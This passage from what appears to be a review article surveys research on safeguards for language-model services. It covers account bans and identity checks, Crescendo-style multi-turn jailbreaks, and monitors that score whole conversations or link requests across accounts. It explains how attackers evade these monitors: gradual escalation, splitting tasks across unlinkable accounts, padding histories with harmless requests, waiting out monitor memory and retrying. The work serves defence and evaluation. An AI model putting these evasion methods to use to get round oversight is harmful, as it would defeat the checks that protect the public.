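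These experiments used images, and text is probably harder to protect in this way. Two sentences can have the same purpose but few words in common, as Karne's rewordings showed. Near-duplicates are also common in legitimate traffic, since a business may send the same instructions with every customer's question. Similarity is therefore more useful when the provider has other evidence that the accounts are connected. Distillers also have less freedom than other attackers to vary their requests, because they need a lot of material on particular skills.

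### How much harm a ban prevents

Slowing attackers down can reduce harm even if some eventually succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the reduction. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

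Their model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Let *a* be the expected number of people who attempt to cause the harm each year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance that someone succeeds after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to work. The expected annual harm is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The harm caused by releasing the model is *R* with the model available minus *R* without it. Safeguards reduce this difference by delaying people. Suppose someone needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 45 days, the work takes 75. If half of those who try would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 75, the safeguards reduce the number who finish by 80%.

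To find the extra time, the company pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time, but it doesn't ban them, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts despite the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

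The time needed to replace an account makes a large difference. If each new account took five hours to obtain, replacing 230 of the 231 accounts in the earlier example would take 1,150 hours, more than six months of full-time work. If a proxy service could supply one account a minute, replacing them would take less than four hours. Price also matters, since $30,000 would buy all 231 accounts if they cost less than about $130 each.

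Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false, although they argue that a company can choose values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which is false when somebody publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use. They therefore simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With values chosen for illustration, the risk took three months to reach the limit, longer than the one month in which the hypothetical company had promised to fix such problems.

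Another assumption is that a novice can use only a fixed number of answers per day and gains nothing from extra ones. This may overstate how useful delays are. Someone who finds a working jailbreak could collect every answer in an afternoon and read them over the following months, so a ban the next day would come too late. The company in the example also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, which could be too late for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues say that their method works poorly for harms that need only a few answers or happen quickly, as some cyberattacks do.

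The model also assumes that safeguards affect only the time people spend. A ban or the prospect of a police report may scare some people into giving up, so on this point the model probably understates the benefit of safeguards. The researchers call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It may be most useful for identifying what a company needs to measure, above all the time and money required to replace a banned account. It does not cover groups or well-funded organisations such as the companies Anthropic accused.

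### Identity checks and their costs

Checking who opens accounts is the most direct way to make them harder to replace. Clymer and colleagues give login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, as an example. OpenAI requires proof of identity or age for some accounts and may disable them until the user provides it. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

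These checks reduce users' privacy. People discuss illnesses, legal problems and political opinions with chatbots, and an identity check can attach a legal name to those conversations, which would make a leak much more damaging. A provider can reduce the risk by having another company inspect the identity documents and send back only a code unique to each person, which stays the same each time that person is checked. The provider could then recognise a returning banned user without learning their name, although the other company would still hold the documents.

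Checks also exclude some people with honest purposes. A refugee may have no accepted identity document, and a journalist in a repressive country may have good reason not to show one. Anthropic's stricter checks affect students and security researchers, who often have little money or unusual needs. The better a check works, the more harm a mistaken ban does, because the person can't just open another account.

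Determined attackers can still borrow, buy or steal an identity, or use someone else's verified account through a proxy service. A provider therefore has to weigh the difficulty that identity checks add for attackers against the burden on everyone else. It can limit that burden by requiring identification only for its riskiest capabilities. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest that university virologists could prove who they are to get access to material the model normally withholds, and lose that access if they broke the rules.

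## Gradual escalation in one conversation: Crescendo and the monitors built against it

Rate limits and bans work against people who trigger many flags, but someone who moves towards a prohibited request in small steps may not trigger any. This escalation happens within a single conversation, so a provider can look for it without knowing who the user is. However, the monitor has to check more than the latest message.

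### How Crescendo works

The best-known form is Crescendo, an attack that Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft published in 2024. The user opens with a harmless question about a broad subject. Each later message builds on what the model wrote and asks for slightly more than it has just provided, so the user may never have to state the prohibited aim. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, describe the model's replies as the attacker's leverage. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation, so its earlier replies can make it more likely to go slightly further in the next one.

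Single messages in a Crescendo attack contain little evidence of harm. If a user asks the model to expand its previous answer, whether the request is harmful depends on that answer. Rate limits don't help either, because the attack takes few messages. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) reports that Crescendo gets past most models in fewer than five turns, though that figure comes from the original research on older models.

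During a Crescendo attack, a model's activations may reflect that the conversation has become harmful even when the model goes on to answer. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They recorded the models' activations and calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless conversations. This difference separated the two groups better in later turns than in early ones, and generally less well when the researchers removed the conversation history. It had little in common with the difference between successful and failed attacks, which they used as a rough measure of refusal.

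A monitor that reads activations could in principle use this information, but Husieva and Alvarez did not test one. Later messages may also be easier to classify just because they are more explicit. A difference calculated from one type of attack worked less well on the other types. Anthropic's probes may similarly work best on the styles of attack in their training data.

### How much the extra turns help

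Researchers disagree about why attacks over several turns succeed. Corll cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that these attacks are roughly equivalent to retrying a single-message attack, but the experiments in Li and colleagues' survey of multi-turn jailbreaks suggested that the arrangement of the turns matters more than their number. A monitor can count suspicious messages if each turn is just another try, but it has to track where the messages are leading if their arrangement matters.

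The largest recent test on current models gives only limited support to the idea that longer conversations help attackers in general. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI banking agent send money to the wrong recipient. It replayed them against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, sometimes with only the attacker's last message and sometimes with the full sequence of messages. The table counts forbidden payments in the parts of the contest where the agent could pay some recipients but not others.

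| Attacks | Last message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages containing structured data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| All others | 9 of 37,140 | 18 of 35,335 |

Nearly all of the 112 successes used one technique, a forged record that the bank's software had already verified the recipient. The technique came from eight contest sessions and worked on seven of the 14 models. For all other attacks, the success rate rose from 0.02% to 0.05%, a difference based on 27 successes in total.

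The replay may understate what a live attacker could do, because it sent each model the same recorded messages whatever the model replied, while a person using Crescendo adapts to every answer. The contest also covered only payments. Software that checked the recipient against a permitted list before each transfer stopped every forbidden payment in 69,297 runs, regardless of what was said in the conversation. Uchibeke's company makes the software, but the result is plausible because the rule is so simple. Most requests to chatbots cannot be checked against such a list, so a monitor has to interpret the conversation.

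### Reading the whole transcript

The simplest form of conversation-level monitoring gives a classifier the entire transcript. Guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard can already accept one. Guida and colleagues divide the judgment into four questions and put each to a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters:

- What would the latest request actually accomplish?
- Is the user claiming authority in order to unlock a restricted answer?
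- Is the conversation as a whole moving towards a harmful goal?
- Is the model's reply harmful?

The question about the whole conversation applies only from the second message on, since the first message has no history. One bad answer is enough to block the turn, because averaging the answers could hide a clear warning in one of them.

They protected a version of the open model Mistral and ran 50 attacks of each kind. For each safeguard, the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of 120 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest that were refused.

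| Safeguard | Crescendo | SafeMT attacks | Human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, each message alone | 0% | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian, each message alone | 0% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 0% | 2% | 14% | 8% |

The guards that checked each message alone also stopped Crescendo, but this is weak evidence of their strength because only five of the 50 Crescendo attacks succeeded even without a safeguard. The other two sets are more informative, and the Cognitive Firewall did clearly better on them. However, the model that graded the attacks came from the same family as the one that ran the firewall, so the two may share blind spots. The firewall also needs three or four model calls for most turns.

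TurnGate, another transcript-based monitor, looks for the first turn where the model's reply would give the user enough help to carry out a harmful task. At each turn, it reads the conversation history and the reply the model is about to send. If a dangerous task needs four pieces of information and the user already has three from earlier answers, the monitor should block the reply containing the fourth, even if that reply would be harmless to someone else. It can allow the earlier turns, since most people who ask those questions have no harmful aim. But it has to recognise which pieces belong to the same task, and by the time it acts, the user already has most of them.

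### Adding up scores turn by turn

An approach that needs less compute gives each turn a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores. Averaging them fails because twenty turns that each score 0.3 have an average of 0.3, the same as one such turn. Corll proves that giving later turns more weight doesn't help, since any weighted average of identical scores equals that score. If the threshold is 0.7, a user could send mildly suspicious messages indefinitely without being flagged.

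A running sum avoids this. Engineers use a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to notice when a factory process starts to drift. It adds each new reading to a total after subtracting an allowance for normal variation. With an allowance of 0.1, the rule for a conversation is:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + score − 0.1)

If every turn in a suspicious conversation scores 0.3, each adds 0.2 to the sum, which reaches 1.0 at the fifth turn. A provider that acts at 1.0 would stop the conversation there. If every turn instead scores 0.05, each would subtract 0.05, but the sum cannot fall below zero, so it stays at zero and the provider never interrupts, however long the conversation lasts.

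Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use a more elaborate combination. A language model scores the latest message, *R*, from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation has shown harmful intent and whether the last reply could help with later harm, and the system combines these judgments into a second number, *H*. The score for the turn is:

score = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

The history counts in full when the latest message looks harmless and *R* is 1, and adds nothing when *R* is 5, because the message is then alarming enough by itself. The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen for three turns in a row. A medium score leads to an answer written under extra safety instructions, and a high one to a refusal.

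Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models from 2024 against two automated multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. It cut the attacks' success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. In over 70% of cases, it first refused at the second turn or later. Two defences designed for single messages kept Tempest's success rate under 7% but let 17–86% of X-Teaming attacks succeed, so whether a monitor needs to remember earlier turns depends heavily on the attack. Guida and colleagues' own version of THRD let 40% of the human-written attacks succeed, so the low figures may not carry over to other attacks.

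After a single refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation. Ma and colleagues argue that later messages probably continue the same attack, and that judging them again would give the attacker more chances. But the rule also means that one false alarm blocks the rest of a harmless conversation. If every harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of a refusal, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would end in a lockout. XSTest, on which refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points for both models, doesn't measure this problem because it consists of single prompts.

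### The peak-plus-accumulation formula

In March 2026, Corll proposed a formula for software that sits between an application and a language model and must decide quickly, without running a second model. It searches each message for phrases in several categories, such as claims of special authority or attempts to plant instructions for later. Each category has a weight, and a turn's score is the total for the categories it matches. The conversation's score, which cannot exceed 1, is then:

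score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The bonuses are 0.2 for scores that keep rising over at least three turns and 0.7 for a run of nearly identical messages. The software blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7. If all four of four turns score 0.5 in the same category, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the software blocks the request. If only one of the four matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is about 0.41, and the software doesn't block the request. Unlike the running sum, the formula uses the share of matching turns instead of their number, so 20 matches in 20 turns add no more than four in four.

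Corll tested it on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them from WildChat. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Its precision was 81.5% on this test, where attacks made up more than 5% of the conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be about 7%, or roughly 13 false alarms for every attack caught. That might be acceptable for a second check but not for blocking people outright.

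The recall figure is also less impressive than it looks. No public collection of suitable attacks existed, so Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from suspicious sentences in another dataset, choosing sentences that fitted the formula's own categories. This made the attacks more uniform than real ones would be. Raising the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77% to 90%, because a whole group of attacks with a highest score of 0.3 reached the threshold of 0.7 together.

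The formula caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, a set of conversations that move gradually toward harm through innocent language. Corll considers such attacks out of scope. If every message scores zero, a method that only combines those scores will give the conversation a zero too.

### Rules about the order of events

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, also search for text patterns but look for particular sequences of events. The software reduces each turn to a selection of 15 possible facts. For example, the user has stated a harmful aim, the user asks the model to continue, the reply contains procedural detail, or the reply is an effective refusal. Ten written rules then specify which combinations count as violations. Four apply to a single exchange and six to two consecutive ones. One of the six is, in slightly simplified notation:

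F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". The rule is broken if the user states a harmful aim at one turn, asks the model to continue at the next, and gets real help. The software checks this using three states. It starts in a searching state, moves to a waiting state when it finds a harmful aim, and reports a violation if the next turn contains the other two facts. Otherwise, it keeps waiting if that turn contains a new harmful aim and returns to searching if it doesn't. Other facts record aims from earlier in the conversation, so that a user can't avoid every rule by changing the subject for one turn.

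A conversation breaks a rule only if the model gives substantive help, so a frightening question followed by a refusal breaks none. Each alarm record lists the rule broken and the turns responsible. To prevent harm rather than only record it, the provider must hold each reply until the check finishes, as with other output checks. The software took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor.

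| Test set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Four guard models caught between 6% and 63% of the same harmful conversations, but they were at a disadvantage because the researchers had them judge each exchange separately. Most of SpecGuard's success also came from its rules for single exchanges. On the English set, those rules alone achieved an F1 of 0.899, and adding the other six rules increased it to 0.942. The six additional rules caught 172 more harmful conversations and raised 14 more false alarms. Following the order of events was therefore useful, but many of these attacks were recognisable from one request and its reply.

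That may explain why SpecGuard caught 90.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData while Corll's formula caught none, although both rely on text patterns. SpecGuard scans the model's replies, whereas Corll's software scans messages from users and tools. In a gradual attack, the user's words can stay vague while the replies become specific. The difference may also come from SpecGuard's larger set of patterns, which its developers refined on several collections of conversations. These patterns, like any others, could miss new wording.

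### Drift, sensitive information and weakening refusals

In July 2026, Mishra and colleagues proposed measuring three gradual changes in a conversation. The first is drift from the opening topic. Software converts the user's opening aim and a summary of the current conversation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures the angle between them:

drift = 1 − cos(angle)

Drift is 0 when the two have the same meaning and rises as the subject changes.

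The software also tracks how sensitive information accumulates, by recording each person or organisation the model has discussed and how much it has revealed about them. More sensitive details have larger weights, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. The software adds up the weights and multiplies the total by the square of the share of details revealed, because a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered facts. If the record has room for six details about a person, revealing one gives a multiplier of 0.03, and revealing five gives 0.69.

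The last signal is weakening refusals. The software marks each of the latest six replies as 1 if it refuses and 0 if it doesn't, then fits a straight line to them. If the model refuses three times and then complies three times, the line falls by about 0.26 per turn, and that is the value of the signal. The line is flat and the signal is zero if the model refuses every time or never refuses, so an attack that never triggers a refusal doesn't change the signal. The software identifies refusals by keywords, and in a check of 200 turns its labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's only 11.5% of the time.

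By default, the framework puts the signals on a common scale, multiplies them by 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and adds the results. This worked poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60 on the researchers' first set of test conversations and 0.52 on a later one. A search for better weights raised the AUROC to 0.78 but gave 95% of the weight to weakening refusals and none to drift.

Mishra and colleagues therefore trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn, along with other information such as the length of each reply and the score from an existing single-message filter. It has about 52,000 parameters, compared with billions in many guard models. CRA-Net did much better than the weighted sum on kinds of attack included in its training data, but when the researchers trained it on four kinds and tested it on a fifth, its average AUROC was only about 0.65.

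### Tests that are too easy

Some of the data for testing these monitors contains clues unrelated to gradual escalation. In the version of the CoSafe dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one. A program that only counts messages would get an AUROC of 1.0. Any monitor that receives the number of turns as input could learn to rely on it, so a high score on this data is not evidence that the monitor can follow a conversation.

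CRA-Bench is meant to remove this clue. Every conversation has eight user messages, and each attack has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. But software generated the conversations from templates, and ordinary language models could easily distinguish the attacks from the harmless conversations. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is not a specialised guard model, had an AUROC of about 1.0 when given the full transcripts.

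The human-written test consisted of 750 attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user messages. CRA-Net's AUROC on it was 0.919, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. That is a respectable result for such a small model trained only on artificial conversations, but Qwen3Guard did better without any training on CRA-Bench. For short conversations, a good guard model that reads the transcript may be enough, and CRA-Net's main advantage is that it needs less computation.

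Even these figures may be too high. The harmless conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the attacks came from people trying to break a model. The two groups probably differ in subject and style as well as purpose, and a classifier can exploit those differences. A harder test would compare attackers with honest users, such as toxicologists or crime writers, who discuss the same subjects at the same length. In practice, a monitor would have to tell these two groups apart.

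### Long conversations

Most of the test conversations are also short. Those in SafeDialBench average about five turns, while real ones can run to dozens. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every turn would read 210 turns' worth of text over a 20-turn conversation (1 + 2 + … + 20), compared with 20 if it read each turn once. The provider can avoid some of this work by saving intermediate results, but they take up storage space.

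Summaries and limited memory need less computing but can lose evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping the people and organisations with the highest risk scores and gradually giving older information less weight. An attacker could exploit this by waiting, or by burying an important turn among long harmless ones. The larger version of CRA-Bench includes the burying attack. Corll's formula has a similar weakness, because harmless turns lower the share of turns with a match.

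A sum that keeps old scores at full weight causes the opposite problem. Suppose a nurse asks about medicines and each question scores 0.15. With an allowance of 0.1, the running sum grows by 0.05 per turn and reaches 1.0 at turn 20, though no question was unusual for a nurse. Raising the allowance to 0.2 would keep the nurse's sum at zero, but the attacker whose messages score 0.3 could continue for ten turns instead of five.

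### Honest conversations that become more sensitive

Many ordinary conversations become more specific and sensitive as they go on. A patient may ask about a diagnosis, then about doses, and finally about which drug combinations are fatal, so as to avoid them. A novelist may begin with a setting and end with a murder. Both conversations move away from their opening topic. The model may also hesitate at first and then help once the purpose is clear, which looks like weakening refusals. A conversation can also become more worrying because the user is in distress, which calls for support rather than a block.

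The false alarms in the published tests fit this pattern. In Corll's tests, they came from role-play, fiction with authority figures and discussions of what AI can do. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, harmless questions about historical figures such as Marie Curie sometimes scored higher for sensitive information than attacks on invented people, because the software detected more real names and places. A history student could therefore score higher than someone compiling a profile of a private person.

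Better context helps with some of these cases. Guida and colleagues instruct their monitor to treat an ordinary mention of a job as plausible, and to flag it only when someone uses a false identity or claimed permission to override the rules. But the monitor can't verify that a user is a nurse, and an attacker can claim to be one. Because the evidence is often ambiguous, a mild response is usually better than refusing for the rest of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues set their default thresholds to trigger warnings instead of blocks, and suggest telling the user which signals contributed without revealing the exact thresholds.

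### Starting a new conversation

All of these monitors lose their evidence when the user opens a new chat, unless the provider carries the score over. In the running-sum example, a user who stopped after four turns would have a score of 0.8, and the next conversation would begin at zero. A new chat also sets the user back, because the model no longer has its earlier replies to build on. If the user pastes those replies into the new chat, the monitor can read them too.

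A provider could keep a score for the whole account and let it fade over several days. This would make starting a new conversation less useful to an attacker, but it would also combine unrelated conversations. One family account might include a teenager's chemistry homework, a parent's question about poisons and a sibling's crime story. The provider would also need records of conversations that users may think they have left behind or deleted. And an account score would not help against someone who divides a task among several accounts.

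## Requests split across conversations and accounts: experiments and the 2025 espionage campaign

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a prohibited task into requests that each look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers. The requests can come from different conversations or accounts, so there may be no single conversation containing the whole task for a monitor to score. The requests also don't have to become more suspicious over time.

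### Why a better classifier is not enough

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. These people needed cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for. As with the earlier question about cleaning products, the wording doesn't reveal the purpose, so even a more accurate classifier has to either allow the fraudulent requests or block honest ones.

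Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, credit two earlier papers with the groundwork. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) described formally how permitted answers can add up to forbidden information. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that an attacker can combine two models to complete a task that neither could complete alone. The attacker gives the task to a weak model without safeguards, which lacks the ability to complete it. The weak model divides the task, passes harmless-looking parts to a strong model that would refuse the whole, and assembles the answers.

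### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses study

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much this method helps an attacker and how easily a provider can detect it. Existing test questions were unsuitable because weak models could already answer many of them and strong models often didn't refuse them. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known set of questions about dangerous subjects.

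The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which three capable models agreed about the answer and, of those, the 1,227 that Claude models refused. They then removed questions that weak models could answer, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement between models instead of expert review, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

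The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions that each strong model helped to answer correctly. Refusals count as wrong answers. The middle column gives the result for the best of four jailbreak methods, including Crescendo.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
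| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5, which the researchers added in a later revision, resisted jailbreaks best, and decomposition had its largest advantage against it. The 1.3% reflects GPT-5's refusals, not its knowledge of biology. GPT-5 still refused or failed to answer about half of the partial questions. Against models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks worked about as well as decomposition or better.

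Decomposition helps mainly because it avoids refusals, not because it uses extra computation. On WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it directly.

The researchers tested whether a guard model could distinguish requests derived from the new, harmful questions from requests derived from WMDP. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests, not far above guessing. After they trained it on a fifth of the data, which gave it examples of the attacks it would face, its AUROC rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests.

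### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

A provider that can connect a user's conversations can judge the user's whole history instead of one request. The simplest way is to give a classifier the user's latest requests, but the model in this study could process fewer than 100 at once. An attacker can keep revealing requests out of the classifier's input by sending enough harmless ones after them.

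Brown and colleagues instead used the trained Llama Guard to score each request for suspicion, and kept a buffer of up to 30 requests per user, chosen by score. A second check processed these requests from most to least suspicious to detect misuse by that user. If it found misuse, the system refused the user's later requests.

Suppose someone has sent 400 requests, and 20 of them, spread evenly through the history, belong to an attack. The latest 30 requests would contain one or two attack requests on average. The 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores would contain all 20 if the scores ranked the requests perfectly.

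With the trained Llama Guard as the second check, AUROC rose from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, was worse at judging single requests (0.71) but better at finding a pattern across a user's requests (0.86). The buffer needs little storage and one extra model call.

Harmless padding also weakens the buffer, because the scores are imperfect. At an AUROC of 0.76, a harmless request has a 24% chance of outscoring a random harmful one. With 380 harmless requests in the history, about 91 would rank above a typical piece of the attack, so many pieces would not get one of the buffer's 30 places. With 20 harmless requests, about five would rank above it. These estimates assume that the padding is as hard to classify as the harmless requests in the test, which were also about dangerous subjects. Requests for cake recipes would be easier to recognize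 as harmless. In the experiment, padding substantially increased false alarms for every classifier.

The buffer also depends on a stable identity. Someone who divides the 20 requests among 20 accounts leaves one in each history.

### TwinGate: linking requests by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a defence that uses no account data. The defence treats all traffic as one stream of anonymous requests and tries to recognise pieces of the same harmful task from their text.

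Ordinary software for comparing texts doesn't help much, because pieces of one task can be about quite different subjects. TwinGate therefore trains a small model called an encoder to give pieces of the same harmful task similar lists of numbers. For one piece and one partner from the same task, the training penalty is:

penalty = −ln(*e*^(*s*/*τ*) / (*e*^(*s*/*τ*) + sum of *e*^(*u*/*τ*)))

Here *s* is the similarity between the two pieces, each *u* is the first piece's similarity to another request in the batch, and *τ* is a constant. If *τ* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and the only other request has a similarity of 0.2, the penalty is 0.26. If that request's similarity rises to 0.8, the penalty rises to 0.69. Training reduces the penalty by making the two pieces more similar to each other and the first piece less similar to other requests.

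The researchers calculate this penalty only for harmful pieces. Harmless requests appear only among the *u* terms, so training moves them away from the harmful clusters without gathering them into clusters of their own. The training data also includes the complete harmful request, so that its pieces can cluster around it even when they look unrelated. Accuracy fell considerably when the researchers removed either feature.

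A second encoder without this training first checks the history for a near-duplicate of each new request. If it finds one, TwinGate copies the earlier decision. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the trained encoder places it close enough to any earlier request. The first piece of an attack therefore normally gets through. In one test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers.

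On tasks absent from the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of the attack in over 76% of cases and flagged under 0.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, a provider with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block up to 2,000. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% of the time against TwinGate, and 18% of the time when it had full access to TwinGate's internals. TwinGate could process over 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for guard models with around seven billion parameters on the same hardware.

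At 1,700 requests per second, however, one graphics card's history of about six million requests fills up in just under an hour, so an attacker could wait for old requests to disappear. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar entries preserved most of the accuracy when the history had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but accuracy fell sharply when it had room for only a tenth.

The harmless requests in the test came mostly from general collections of instructions and conversations, so the low false positive rate is weak evidence of how often honest users who want the same information as the attackers would be flagged.

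### Clustering the work of AI agents

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues extended the problem to AI agents in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026). They built a system in which one model receives a hacking exercise, divides it into what look like ordinary engineering jobs and gives each to a separate agent. The model in charge, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the hard exercises alone but solved 37–40% of them when it directed stronger agents. A monitor that checked one agent's work at a time caught nearly all attacks confined to a single session, but only about a fifth of the distributed ones.

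Their defence scores each request, groups it with similar requests from all accounts and keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. Several moderate scores can together pass a threshold, as with a running sum over one conversation, and a language model then reads those requests as a set. About 99% of requests took almost no longer than with an ordinary monitor.

The gain was moderate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-refusal rate. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks, and the researchers found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

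Six people with full knowledge of the system then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter the pieces of an attack across clusters, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same attempt when they switch accounts.

### Two worlds with identical logs

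Clustering and TwinGate both assume that related requests belong together. Two of TwinGate's developers, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, examined that assumption in the August 2026 paper on unlinkable identities. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers reach the same person. The two groups can differ because an attacker can use accounts that the service can't connect and combine the answers on a private computer.

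A dangerous task may need three pieces, and three accounts may each ask for one. The accounts could belong to three strangers, none of whom has all the pieces, or to one person who gets all three. If the service's logs are identical in both cases, any rule based on them makes the same decisions in both. Letting the requests through causes harm if one person controls the accounts, and blocking one refuses an honest user if they belong to strangers.

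This argument also applies to more capable monitors. Scores, summaries, activations and draft answers all come from the same requests, so they are also the same in both worlds. A monitor can use them to determine what a request provides, but not who will combine the answers.

The researchers then calculated how well an ideal defender could do. It knows exactly which piece each request provides and which requests the service can link. If honest users and attackers both arrive through new accounts and each attacker tries once, the lowest achievable share of successful attacks is:

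success rate = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block. *D* is the total, across all tasks, of honest users' requests for each task's least requested piece. Suppose there is one task, and honest users make 10, 40 and 200 requests for its three pieces. The provider can stop every attack by always refusing the first piece, which blocks 10 harmless requests. If it is willing to block only five on average, it can refuse that piece half the time, and half the attacks will succeed.

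The test data contained 11,393 harmless requests for pieces of 91 tasks, and *D* was 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean blocking 17.5% of these harmless requests. A provider that blocked only 1% of them, or about 114, would still let about 94% of attacks succeed.

### When accounts help, and what retries do

The ideal defender does much better if honest users have recognisable accounts. If the people who ask for a certain piece are long-standing customers and attackers use new accounts, the provider can serve the customers and refuse newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement in the data, this stopped all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. But across a large sample of arrangements between the most and least favourable, a rule against newcomers that blocked 1% of these harmless requests typically let about 80% of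 attacks succeed.

Retries remove most of this advantage. If users may try up to *R* times, the formula becomes:

success rate = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1) × *β*)))

Here *β* is the share of harmless requests the provider is willing to block, and *d* is the share it would have to block to stop every single-attempt attack. With *β* at 1% and *d* at about 0.8%, no attack succeeds on the first attempt. If attackers get two attempts, 37% of attacks succeed, and with 16 attempts, 92% do. Honest users also retry after a refusal, so a provider that keeps refusing a piece blocks more harmless requests and reaches its limit sooner.

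This result depends on how one counts the harm to honest users. If each refused user counts once, however often the provider refuses them, the formula no longer includes the number of attempts. A provider might reasonably prefer that count, since refusing the same question ten times is not ten times as bad as refusing it once.

Attackers can also learn from retries, because they see whether a request passed and can then change the wording or the account. Suppose a task needs four pieces and each request for a piece has an independent 10% chance of passing. An attacker who tries once per piece gets all four 0.01% of the time, but one who tries 20 times per piece gets them about 60% of the time. To prevent this, the provider must consistently refuse every version of at least one piece, including the versions honest users send. The provider gets less useful feedback than the attacker, because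 it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

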